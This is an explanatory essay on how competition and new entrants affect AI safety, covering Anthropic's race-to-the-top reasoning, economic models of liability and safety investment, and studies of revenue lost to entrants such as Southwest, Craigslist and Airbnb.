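Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company thinks it can't do its safety research with models that lag behind the most advanced ones. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Anthropic admitted that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and called the decision to pursue it a balancing act.

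Being at the frontier also gives a company influence. Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but much better for one that is.

Critics reply that a careful company won't stay careful under commercial pressure. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting that year, attributes this more to sincerity than to greed in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh thinks that staff who believe their company is likelier than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. If Zarkesh is right, hiring more idealistic people won't prevent those compromises. In this account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see advancing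 the frontier as desirable.

Amodei offers an answer of sorts in his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed Anthropic's recent failings. One was a rewrite of its safety policy that dropped a promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility and lists choices that cost Anthropic money. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in hacking and released them generally. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

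Amodei picked the examples and judged the costs himself, and Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Still, delaying a leading model for four months is a real sacrifice, and it shows that commercial pressure hasn't removed all of the company's caution. It doesn't show that rivals responded, which the race to the top also requires.

Amodei and his critics disagree about how rivals respond as Anthropic grows. He thinks a leader has more influence on the others. Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics* that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic once it becomes a credible competitor for revenue and contracts. Both could be right about different practices, because a rival may want to match the practices that help Anthropic take its contracts but have little reason to adopt a restriction that would lose it more.

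### Whether rivals copy more than the surface

Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he says that Anthropic supported this research for three or four years with no commercial use for it and published the results. Other companies then set up their own teams, some because they found the work inspiring and others, he thinks, because they didn't want to look like the irresponsible one. New recruits also help spread the message, because Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once rivals copy a practice, it no longer sets Anthropic apart, and the company has to come up with another.

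He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within months of Anthropic publishing its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months to publish its own framework. Dubach questions whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind were copying Anthropic, since developers facing similar regulatory pressure might have written similar policies independently. Settling this would require knowing what those companies would have published without Anthropic.

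In Amodei's examples, rivals copied research teams and published policies, which reduce sales very little. They seem less likely to have copied practices that reduce sales more, though Amodei doesn't remark on this. As far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier developer that restricts sales to companies under Chinese control, and competitors have used its strict biology filters to their advantage. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect if firms copy mainly to look responsible.

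External safety also depends on the least careful developer, which may never be influenced by admiration for Anthropic. *Don't rely on a race to the top* therefore argues for rules that set a minimum standard for all developers, and adds that Anthropic hasn't claimed its example would be enough. Amodei's 2026 essay also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

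### The argument over Claude 3

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version beat competing models on most common tests. Many people in the AI safety community complained that the release would worsen the AI race. Some of its defenders answered that this complaint failed to distinguish between two ways a rival might sacrifice safety.

An incumbent can respond to a competitor by cutting testing. If OpenAI brought its next model forward by three months, it couldn't shorten training, because the new model had to beat Claude 3, so it would probably cut time from product work or safety tests. People who didn't expect the next model to be catastrophic weren't very worried about this, but it could set a precedent for later models that might be. It could also backfire on OpenAI, since an embarrassing release might create pressure for more testing the next time.

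The other is to move staff and computing power from safety research to capabilities. That is hard to do quickly with existing teams, because the skills are different. New hires and new chips are easier to redirect, and a developer with a comfortable lead might have given more of them to safety. Outsiders would find this loss hard to detect, because developers don't announce the safety hires they would otherwise have made. Claude 3 was probably too small an advance to cause much of either, because it arrived a year after GPT-4 and Google had already published strong results for Gemini Ultra.

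*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a 2024 forum post, goes further, arguing that the release may have slowed the race. A single clear leader can expect large profits, which attract investors. When several developers are equal, investors don't know which will win and expect lower prices whichever does, so they invest less. In the post's rough illustration, OpenAI gets a third as much money once it has an equal. This matches the finding in *Power Couple?* that a second developer lowers the return on capability, but investment since then doesn't seem to have slowed much. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026. A single dominant developer might have attracted even more, though it is hard to see why Google or Meta would have spent less while trying to catch it.

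Some critics cared less about the race than about a promise they believed Anthropic had made. Several people, including an investor, thought it had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". An Anthropic employee replied in the post's comments that staff had only described their general thinking about strategy. A commenter in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another forum discussion, asked the company directly and learned that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond it. Whoever is right about the earlier conversations, the confusion weakens the race to the top, because rivals can't respond to a company's restraint if they don't know what it has promised.

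### What the view predicts

Both strands depend on business stealing, in which an entrant takes customers from incumbents. If all of an entrant's sales came from market expansion, incumbents would lose no customers and have little reason to fix their products. They might still copy the entrant's safety practices if it took recruits or good publicity from them.

| Outcome | Competition as discipline | Race to the top |
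|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' revenue | Falls below what it would have been, most of all where the entrant's product is similar | Falls if the careful entrant succeeds, though its precautions cost it some sales |
| Quality | Prices fall and products improve faster where a close rival enters | Improves faster, because the careful entrant has to keep up with the frontier |
| Product safety | Rises | Rises |
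| External safety | Unchanged or lower, unless the law or public opinion intervenes | Rises as incumbents copy the entrant |

The predictions on quality are less certain than they look, since economic theory is divided on whether more competition brings more innovation. The two strands differ most on external safety, where the race to the top directly contradicts the race models. Evidence for the race to the top would have to show incumbents adopting a safety practice after a careful entrant did, before any law required it, and to their own disadvantage. Dubach suggests comparing how quickly rivals match each other's capabilities with how quickly they adopt each other's safety practices, and judged in 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster.

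## The view that it depends on who can see and who pays for harm

A third view combines parts of the race models and the case for competition. It expects entry to improve product safety where buyers can see and value it, but to leave external safety unimproved or erode it unless the law makes developers pay for the damage. Researchers have studied versions of this question in airlines, banks and vehicle testing, but the argument comes from economic theory, much of it written with cars, medicines and restaurant meals in mind.

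### Which buyers set the quality

A firm that charges everyone the same price has little reason to care how much its most devoted customers value quality, because they will buy anyway. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributed the problem to prices, because a firm can't learn from them how much quality is worth to buyers who aren't close to leaving.

Suppose a developer charges 100 customers $20 a month each. Sixty of them run the model on medical records and would pay $10 more for a version less likely to leak them. The other forty use it to draft emails and would pay only $1 more. The safeguard costs $4 per customer, or $400 in total, and is worth $640 to the customers combined. But if the developer adds it and raises the price by $1, it earns $3 less per customer. If it raises the price by $10, the email writers leave and it loses their $800 a month. Both options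 reduce its profit, so it leaves the safeguard out.

Gaudin (2022), in *Quality and Imperfect Competition*, extends the analysis to markets with several sellers, where a buyer about to leave one seller may go to a rival. Suppose a rival arrives, and the sixty careful customers would move to it if it had the safeguard and the incumbent didn't. Losing them would cost the incumbent $1,200 a month, while adding the safeguard and charging $1 more would cost it $300, so it would now do better to add the safeguard. If the email writers were the ones shopping around, the rival would push the incumbent towards a lower price instead. Gaudin finds that competing sellers can offer too little quality even when all buyers value it equally, if price changes move customers between rivals more than quality changes do.

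Developers can reduce the problem by selling different versions to different buyers. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts that businesses and governments will be more averse to risk than consumers, who may know little about what they are buying. If so, an entrant that competes for business contracts should do more to improve an incumbent's safety than one that launches another consumer chatbot.

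### Why more sellers can mean less safety

The traditional legal analysis of dangerous products found that the number of sellers has no effect on safety. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out the reasoning. Suppose a precaution costs the seller $3 per unit and leaves the buyer with $2 of expected harm. A buyer who can see this pays $2 less, so the seller's margin falls by $5. A weaker precaution that costs $1 and leaves $5 of expected harm reduces the margin by $6. The seller does best by minimizing the sum of precaution cost and expected harm, however many rivals it has, and this is also best for society. If the law makes the seller compensate buyers in full, buyers stop deducting the harm from the price they will pay, but the seller pays for it directly and so makes the same choice.

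This result requires safety costs to rise in proportion to sales, which fits a car's seat belts better than an AI model's testing. A developer pays for most testing and safety training once, however many customers it has. In Daughety and Reinganum's model of such up-front costs, competition discourages safety spending because each seller has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. It also encourages safety spending because a safer product takes customers from rivals, especially when the products are close substitutes.

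The market from the first section, where price is 12 minus the quantity sold, shows how these forces combine. Suppose one seller takes a precaution that makes its subscriptions worth 10 cents more to every buyer, and the other sellers don't match it.

| Sellers | Products | Subscriptions each sells before the change | Gain to the seller that adds the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 6 | $0.60 |
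| 2 | partly interchangeable | 4.8 | $0.51 |
| 2 | identical | 4 | $0.54 |
| 3 | identical | 3 | $0.46 |
| 5 | identical | 2 | $0.34 |

A precaution with an up-front cost of 40 cents is worthwhile with up to three sellers but not with five. With two sellers, the gain from taking precautions is larger when their products are identical than when they are partly interchangeable, because each seller then takes enough business from its rival to make up for some of the lost sales. With more than two sellers and very similar products, firms can spend more on safety than is best for society, because part of each firm's gain comes from taking rivals' sales.

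As products become more alike, safety in this model first falls and then, once they are close substitutes, rises. But adding a seller always lowers the safety of each seller's product, even though buyers see everything. This counts against the claim that competition always raises visible safety, unless entry also does something else, such as giving careful buyers an alternative or bringing in new customers. If demand triples when a second, identical seller arrives, the incumbent's gain from the precaution rises from $0.60 to $1.61. The incumbent then spends more on safety than before, though its gain would have been $1.81 if demand had tripled without the rival.

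### When a reputation is worth protecting

Buyers often can't judge a product until they have used it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that buyers tell each other when a seller delivers less than it promised, so the seller loses all its future customers. Even so, the seller will cheat unless the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain.

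Suppose an honest developer makes a profit of $10 million a year. At an interest rate of 5%, its future profits are worth $200 million, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than $210 million in a year. If competition pushes prices down to cost, the developer has no future profit to lose, and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. Buyers must therefore pay more than cost to get quality they can't inspect, a premium that Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money".

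Entry can also shorten the time an incumbent expects to earn the premium. If a better model has an even chance of taking all the incumbent's customers after each year, the $10 million a year is worth only $18 million, and a profit of about $19 million from cheating would be enough to tempt the incumbent.

In Klein and Leffler's model, though, new firms don't erode the price premium. Buyers know what quality costs to produce, so they distrust any seller that charges too little. Entrants compete instead by spending on advertising and expensive signs, and they can recover that money only by staying honest. This works less well for AI, where costs fall so fast that buyers can't easily tell whether a cheap model was made efficiently or carelessly. Market growth strengthens the effect of reputation, since a firm that expects more customers later has more to lose and needs a smaller premium to stay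 honest.

A developer's concern for its reputation with customers protects only the people whose injuries those customers notice and care about. If the victims are strangers to the customers, the developer may not lose any customers.

### Harm to outsiders

*Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005), a draft of the article that developed the up-front cost model, also considers harm to bystanders. A buyer who expects an uncompensated loss can pay less for the product, but a bystander isn't buying it. Suppose a precaution costs $2 per unit and prevents $5 of uncompensated harm. If the harm would fall on buyers, they pay $5 more for the safer product and the seller takes the precaution, but if it would fall on bystanders, the seller gains nothing from the precaution and doesn't take it.

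Entry increases the share of earnings a seller loses by voluntarily protecting outsiders. If a single seller in the market above spends $1 per subscription on this protection and buyers don't value it, its earnings fall by 16%, from $36 to $30.25. If the seller has an identical rival that doesn't match the spending, its earnings fall by 31%, from $16 to $11.11, and more than half of the loss goes to the rival.

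Liability can restore the incentive by making the seller pay the victims. In the example, a seller that has to pay the full $5 will spend $2 to avoid it. If it expects to pay only 30% of the harm, because some victims never sue and the law caps damages, the $2 precaution would save it only $1.50, so it leaves the precaution out. Liability can also weaken the incentive when it covers harm to outsiders but the seller invests in safety mainly to attract buyers. Suppose a safety improvement cuts the harm to outsiders by 10% per unit sold but raises sales by 15%. The seller's total bill to outsiders goes up by 3.5%, which gives it a reason to hold back on safety.

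### The conditions for responsible AI development

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They write that in most industries, market forces, liability and regulation give companies reasons to be careful. In their view, markets do this well if companies and customers both know how safe the products are, customers prefer safer products, and companies care about their long-term relationships with customers and regulators.

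AI falls short on most of these counts. Customers can't evaluate a complex model any more than airline passengers can evaluate flight software. Developers may not understand their own systems well enough to know the risks. The people an AI system harms are often not the people who bought it. For example, a biased tool for judging the risk of releasing defendants before trial harms the defendants, not the court that bought it. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and companies can move to another country if they dislike the rules.

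Competition then weakens whatever safety incentives remain, because time spent on safety lets rivals get ahead. Askell and colleagues compare this with a price war, in which firms also end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Unlike a price war, which mostly benefits the public, a race to cut safety also harms people outside the market. They think drug companies mostly avoid such a race, despite having good reason to hurry, because regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive. On this account, the effect of entry on safety depends on how much of the harm developers already pay for.

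The argument holds only if being first is worth something. Latecomers can copy a leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if that is worth more than being first, companies have little reason to rush. If a race develops, they can still maintain safety while competing on everything else. This is easier if they trust each other, and if they have much to gain when all are careful and much to lose when none are. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only one to cheat. A new entrant could weaken several of these conditions, especially if the others have no reason yet to trust it.

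### A developer and its business customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how these incentives work when one developer sells access to a language model to several firms that compete with each other. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the developer's.

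The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the developer. After that, the agencies decide how much safety training to add using their own data, and finally how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the developer collected and k is the amount the agency added. The cost that would remain with perfect training is a, while b is how expensive accidents are and β is how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for booking trips than the agency's own.

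Suppose b is 40 cents, β is 1 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer collects 16 units of data, they help the agency as much as 4 units of its own would, and accidents cost the agency 10 cents per sale. If the agency adds 4 units of its own, that cost falls to 5 cents. The developer would have to collect 48 more units to get the same reduction, but its data helps every agency. If a unit of data costs both of them the same, it is cheaper for the developer to collect the extra data once there are more than 12 agencies.

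An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. The sales it takes benefit that agency but not the agencies as a group, so each invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with β = 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, in cases where the agencies do some of the training themselves. It sets the total safety level with two competing agencies at 100.

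| Competing agencies | Safety level they choose | Level that maximizes industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

As competition increases, both columns fall because each agency has a smaller share of the same market, but the gap between them widens. Agencies can invest more than the industry would like without investing too much. If travellers' gains from cheaper trips also count, agencies in this example invest too little when there are two or five of them and too much when there are ten.

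The developer receives only part of the value its safety training creates, because each fee splits the gain from that agency's deal. Suppose further training would cost it $1 million and save five agencies $300,000 each. With equal bargaining power, it can raise its fees by only $750,000 in total, so it doesn't do the training, although everyone together would be $500,000 better off. The agencies would be willing to cover the $250,000 shortfall together, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has decided. When ρ is 0.5 and the developer charges flat fees, equal bargaining leads it to collect about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize industry profit. It collects even less if it charges per token, because per-token fees raise an agency's cost of making each sale. A dollar of fees then costs the agency more than a dollar, so the developer can't charge as much.

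### A second developer

In Tsoy's main model, the developer's customers compete with each other. Tsoy considers entry by a rival developer only in an appendix, and argues that it would lower the incumbent's fees but leave its safety investment unchanged. An agency that can switch to another model can bargain harder, but extra safety training is still worth as much to it as before, and the developer still gets the same share of that value. By contrast, if a developer always spent a tenth of its revenue on safety, lower fees would mean less safety.

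The argument holds as long as the incumbent keeps its customers. The incumbent's return on safety training grows with the number of businesses it serves, so a rival that took half of them would halve that return. With ρ at 0.5, Tsoy's formula for the developer's investment then gives a quarter as much safety data. If the agencies already do some training of their own, they would make up the shortfall, and travellers would be no less safe. But the incumbent would still invest less in safety, which matters for any kind of safety that its customers can't or won't supply themselves.

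The threat of entry can lower an incumbent's fees even if no rival enters. If a rival could offer one agency a model with the same safety training at a fee that covers its costs, the incumbent would have to limit its own fees. With flat fees and equal bargaining power, it then makes a profit only if it serves more than two agencies, because it can spread the cost of training over all of them. Several developers can survive only if agencies also face some cost of switching, since otherwise the developers would undercut each other until none of them made money. An open-weight model can lower fees in the same way as a potential rival, but an agency that adopts one without any safety training from its maker has only its own data to rely on and generally ends up with a less safe product.

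Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice. It excludes catastrophes, which wouldn't fit its assumptions that accidents become steadily rarer with more data, that the harm falls on a paying customer, and that safety training never makes an AI less useful. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons don't fit the last two assumptions, because they protect people who aren't customers and block legitimate biologists.

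In this model, liability has a limited effect even on everyday errors. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and nothing else changes. Adding new liability raises safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new liability mainly makes AI less profitable for everyone, which can reduce safety investment.

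### What buyers can't see

On this view, competition improves product safety only if buyers can tell how safe products are. If they can't, and the law doesn't make sellers pay for harm, Daughety and Reinganum point out that a seller will spend nothing on safety and sensible buyers will expect that. A safer product also can't win customers from competitors if buyers don't know it is safer. Buyers may also judge the whole industry together, as when someone gives up on chatbots after one bad answer. In one model Daughety and Reinganum describe, buyers know only the average safety of all products on sale, so part of the benefit of each firm's care goes to its competitors.

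This objection is strong but doesn't apply equally to all failures. A company knows when an agent has deleted its files, and can tell others. It may never learn that an agent leaked them, or may find out years later. Competition is much more likely to fix the first problem. Askell and colleagues add that waiting for failures to reveal which products are safe exposes people to those failures in the meantime. CNAS wants AI companies to disclose more so that customers and investors can reward the careful ones. It also wants them to report some severe risks to the government, especially those in internal systems that customers never see.

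### Losses too large to recover

A developer can't pay out more than it has, so liability gives weak protection against the worst outcomes. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion. A precaution that halves the risk would reduce expected harm by $50 billion but save the developer only $500 million. It would save an entrant worth $1 billion, with the same chance of causing the same harm, only $5 million. Entry by smaller firms would therefore tend to weaken the protection liability gives against the worst outcomes.

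Askell and colleagues note that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, and that insurers may not be able to cover such losses either. CNAS recommends supporting a market for AI insurance and settling liability in legislation before accidents happen, which could help with large but insurable harms. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are hard to trace to one company. Liability also depends on courts keeping up with the technology and being able to enforce a judgment after a catastrophe. These limits weaken the remedy in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where only a penalty on the firm that caused the disaster could stop a developer that expects its rival to deploy anyway.

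For these reasons, Askell and colleagues think that if AI progress comes in sudden leaps, industry standards or international oversight that apply before release may do more than lawsuits afterwards. Such rules also affect entry. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never lowers safety investment, but a strict one can make the developer unprofitable and drive it out of the market.

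## How much revenue entrants took from incumbents in other industries

All three views assume that entrants take some business from incumbents. Economists have tried to measure how much they take in industries much older than AI, partly because Mankiw and Whinston showed that business stealing can lead more firms to enter a market than is best for society.

Many more firms can enter a market than is best for society. Take the market from the first section, where the price is 12 minus the quantity sold, and suppose each seller pays $2.25 to set up. Society does best with three sellers. A fourth would still enter, because it would earn $5.76 before set-up costs. But it would take three quarters of its sales from the other three and add only $1.62 to the value that buyers get, less than its set-up cost. Firms keep entering until there are seven and each only just covers its set-up cost. Society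 then gets $55 of value after set-up costs, compared with $61 with three sellers. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that in markets of this kind, thirteen firms enter when five would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best.

The variety that entrants add offsets business stealing to a degree that depends on buyers' tastes. Under one standard model of those tastes, the variety effect is always larger and too few firms enter, while under another, business stealing is always larger and too many enter. Theory alone therefore can't determine whether a real market has too many or too few entrants.

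### Radio stations

*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1999) was the first attempt to estimate the waste caused by too many firms entering a market. Radio suits the problem because a station costs about the same to run however many people listen. If a new station draws its audience from existing ones, advertisers gain very little from the money spent running it.

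"Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting" (Berry and Waldfogel, 1999) uses data from 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how total listening and advertising revenue changed with the number of stations. Berry and Waldfogel had no figures for station costs, so they inferred them from the number of stations in each city. If a city has twenty stations and no one opens another, a station must cost less than it earns as one of twenty and more than it would earn as one of twenty-one. They concluded that free entry cost stations and advertisers 45% of the industry's revenue, compared with the number of stations that would have been best for those two groups combined.

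That sum leaves out the value of radio to listeners, which can't be worked out from prices because they pay nothing. Berry and Waldfogel estimated that free entry would produce the best number of stations if extra programming were worth about three times as much to listeners as the extra audience was worth to advertisers, which isn't absurd.

One weakness of the study is that it compares different cities rather than the same city before and after a station opened, and cities with many stations may differ in other ways. Another is that its cost estimates assume anyone could open a station, although American broadcasters need a licence. The study also assumes that all stations are alike. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2016) lets stations differ in both style and quality, and still finds that a planner who cared only about stations and advertisers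 would close 50–60% of the stations in most formats.

This evidence doesn't give a displacement rate. The 45% is the combined loss of value to stations and advertisers, much of it from duplicated running costs, rather than the revenue incumbents lost to newcomers. It does suggest that new stations took much of their revenue from existing ones, because otherwise advertisers would have lost far more if half the stations had closed.

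### Losses before the entrant has sold anything

In the airline industry, an incumbent's losses can begin before the entrant has any customers on a route. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) studied Southwest, a low-fare American airline that was expanding quickly, between 1993 and 2004. When Southwest already flew from Cleveland and then opened at Washington Dulles, rivals on the Cleveland–Dulles route could see that it would probably enter that route too. Once Southwest served both airports on a route, it started flying the route in about 18.5% of quarters, roughly 70 times the rate when it served only one. Southwest went on to enter 533 of the 704 routes that the study identified as threatened in this way.

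They compared seven major airlines' fares on each of those routes with fares on the same route two to three years earlier, after removing any general change in the same airline's fares that quarter. Incumbents' fares were 17% lower by the time Southwest was operating at both airports, 24% lower if the threat lasted three quarters or more without Southwest entering the route, and 29% lower some time after it entered. Fares began to fall about three quarters before Southwest arrived at the second airport, which is consistent with its usual practice of announcing a new airport about six months ahead.

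More than half of the fall in fares came before Southwest's first flight. A before-and-after study that measured the change from the day of entry would have missed that part of the fall, because it would have used the already reduced fares as its baseline.

Higher fuel or labour costs don't explain the pattern. Adding controls for airport operating costs barely changes it, and incumbents left fares alone on routes to a nearby airport in the same city. It is less clear why incumbents cut fares before Southwest entered. They may have hoped to keep it out, since they seem to have cut less on routes it had already committed to fly, where lower fares were unlikely to deter it. But Goolsbee and Syverson had too few such routes to be sure.

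Fares fell 29% after Southwest entered, but the best estimate is that incumbents carried 39% more passengers, which would have left their revenue on those routes almost unchanged. The passenger estimate is so imprecise that the data fit anything from a fifth fewer passengers to more than twice as many. Taking the fare cut as given, incumbents' revenue could have fallen by about 40% or risen by more than 60%.

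We can't calculate a displacement rate, the ratio of incumbents' lost revenue to the entrant's revenue, from this evidence. After Southwest enters, the estimate of incumbents' losses is too uncertain, and Southwest's revenue would also have to be added up route by route. Before it enters, the ratio is undefined because Southwest has no revenue on the route, even though incumbents are already charging a fifth less. Measuring an entrant's effect by its sales would therefore miss the effect in those quarters.

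### A rival that charges nothing

The ratio is also hard to interpret when the entrant gives its product away. Craigslist, a website where people could post classified advertisements for free, spread city by city across the United States, where local newspapers charged for them. Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, used this gradual spread for a difference-in-differences comparison. In the published version, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, they found that newspapers that relied more on classified advertising cut their classified rates more after Craigslist arrived.

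Craigslist also hurt parts of the newspapers' business in which it didn't compete. According to a summary by NYU Stern, where Seamans teaches, these papers raised subscription prices by 3.3%, lost 4.4% of their circulation and cut display advertising rates by 3.1%. Newspapers keep subscription prices low partly because readers attract advertisers, so they have less reason to subsidize subscriptions when each reader brings in less advertising money. A later paper by Djourelova, Durante and Martin, *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, also found that newspapers cut newsroom staff.

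NYU Stern's *Robert Seamans' research on the impact of Craigslist on the newspaper industry* (2016) reproduces part of an article in The Nation that credits Seamans and Zhu with finding that a thousand newspapers lost $5 billion to Craigslist between 2000 and 2007, an average of $5 million each. The exact displacement rate, meaning the newspaper revenue lost per dollar Craigslist earned, can't be calculated without Craigslist's revenue for those years, but it must have been far above 1. If Craigslist had earned as much as $500 million, the rate would have been 10. Most of the lost revenue stayed with advertisers, who no longer had to pay for their ads.

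Papers that relied little on classified advertising presumably lost something to Craigslist too, so using them as the comparison group understates the damage. But other websites for jobs, cars and homes were growing in the same years and would have hurt the same papers that Craigslist did, so those sites may have caused some of the loss that the study attributes to Craigslist.

### What Airbnb took from hotels

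Airbnb, which lets people rent out rooms in their homes, is the case with the best data, but careful studies of it disagree.

Zervas, Proserpio and Byers (2017), in *The Rise of the Sharing Economy*, compared changes in room revenue at about 3,000 Texas hotels from 2003 to 2014, between cities where Airbnb spread and cities where it didn't. A 10% increase in Airbnb listings reduced hotel revenue by 0.39%. Listings in Austin grew from about 450 to over 8,500 between 2010 and 2014, which works out to a loss of roughly 10% of hotel revenue there. Most of the loss came from lower room prices rather than empty rooms. Budget hotels lost the most and luxury hotels hardly anything, and hotels without meeting rooms lost more than those that catered to business travellers.

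The result comes almost entirely from Austin, and without that city the loss is too small to distinguish from zero. It also depends on letting each city have its own growth trend. Without those trends, Airbnb appears to have slightly raised hotel revenue, although the effect is statistically insignificant. Zervas and colleagues suggest that an increasingly popular city attracts both hotel guests and Airbnb hosts, so Airbnb can appear to raise hotel revenue when the city's popularity is the cause. That seems right, and it may explain why *Understanding AirBnB in Fourteen European Cities* (2017) found that more listings were associated with emptier hotels but higher room rates, leaving total hotel revenue about the same or slightly higher.

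Zervas and colleagues' study gives no displacement rate because they had no figures for what Airbnb hosts earned. *The Welfare Effects of Peer Entry* (Farronato and Fradkin, 2022) uses booking data that includes those earnings, supplied by Airbnb, where Fradkin had worked. It fits a model of how travellers choose between hotels and Airbnb to the ten American cities where Airbnb was largest, then removes Airbnb from the model to estimate what 2014 would have looked like without it.

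In that simulated world, 62% of Airbnb's guests would have stayed with friends, gone elsewhere or stayed at home instead of taking a hotel room. The other 38% would have taken one, but based on the revenue figures, hotels lost much more than 38 cents for each dollar that hosts earned.

| Airbnb in ten US cities, 2014 | Hotel revenue lost | Hosts' revenue | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nights | $435 million | $517 million | 0.84 |
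| Peak nights | $101 million | $145 million | 0.70 |
| All other nights | $334 million | $372 million | 0.90 |
| Extra effect of doubling the number of listings | $173 million | $155 million | 1.12 |

The rates come from dividing Farronato and Fradkin's totals. Peak nights are nights when at least one class of hotel in the city was 95% full.

The rate is far above 0.38 for two reasons. First, hotel rooms cost more than Airbnb rooms, about $184 a night against $118, so each guest who switched cost hotels more than the host gained. The 38% of Airbnb guests who would have taken a hotel account for about $300 million of the loss, or 59 cents per dollar of host revenue. Second, competition lowered the average hotel price by about a dollar, so hotels also lost about $130 million on guests who never considered Airbnb. Hotels sold 146 million room-nights that year, against Airbnb's 4.4 million, so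 even a small price drop was a large loss relative to host revenue.

On peak nights, as many as 87% of Airbnb's guests would not have found or wanted a hotel room. Hotels sold just as many rooms on those nights as they would have without Airbnb, but they couldn't charge as much for them because hosts added rooms when prices rose. Hosts respond to prices about three times as strongly as hotels do. A hotel has a fixed number of rooms, but thousands of people decide to rent out a spare room when prices jump for a festival or New Year's Eve. Zervas and colleagues found the same effect in Austin, where hotels became less able to raise prices during the South by Southwest festival even as the festival grew.

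The last row of the table shows a further simulation in which Airbnb has twice as many listings. Each additional dollar hosts earn in this case costs hotels more than a dollar. The new listings mostly lower the price of existing ones, so hosts' revenue grows slowly, while the cheaper rooms put more pressure on hotels. The effect of an entrant's early sales on incumbents may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of its later sales.

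These rates are uncertain. The host figures appear to leave out the fees that Airbnb kept, and counting those would lower the first rate from 0.84 to about 0.75. Farronato and Fradkin also fitted their model to a survey in which Airbnb asked guests in four cities what they would have done without it. About 32% said they wouldn't have booked a hotel, and that share rose to 62% once the model allowed for full hotels and higher prices. A Morgan Stanley survey, which also covered resorts and European cities, found that 58% of users had replaced something other than a hotel. Fitting the model to the 58% figure would lower the estimate of hotels' losses. *Airbnb, Hotels, and Localized Competition* (2022), which also simulates the removal of Airbnb, finds that only 28% of Airbnb guests would have chosen a hotel, and that hotels lost €1.8 million a night.

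Lastly, the simulation covers the short run, when hotels can't build or close. Zervas and colleagues found that a new hotel in Texas took about four years from early planning to opening, so hotels had not had time to respond by building or closing.

### What moves the rate, and which of it applies to AI

Newspapers were vulnerable to Craigslist because it could entirely replace their classified ads, the classified business wasn't growing, and the site could easily handle more ads. Hotels did better against Airbnb because they were sometimes full and many of Airbnb's guests were new customers. Luxury hotels were safest, since few of their guests saw a spare room as an alternative.

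AI shares features with both. The number of buyers and the range of uses are growing quickly, as they did for Airbnb, and that growth should hold the rate down. Leading models also have different strengths, though they are more alike than a spare room and a luxury hotel. A developer that makes its money from programmers should lose more to a good new coding model than to a good new chatbot.

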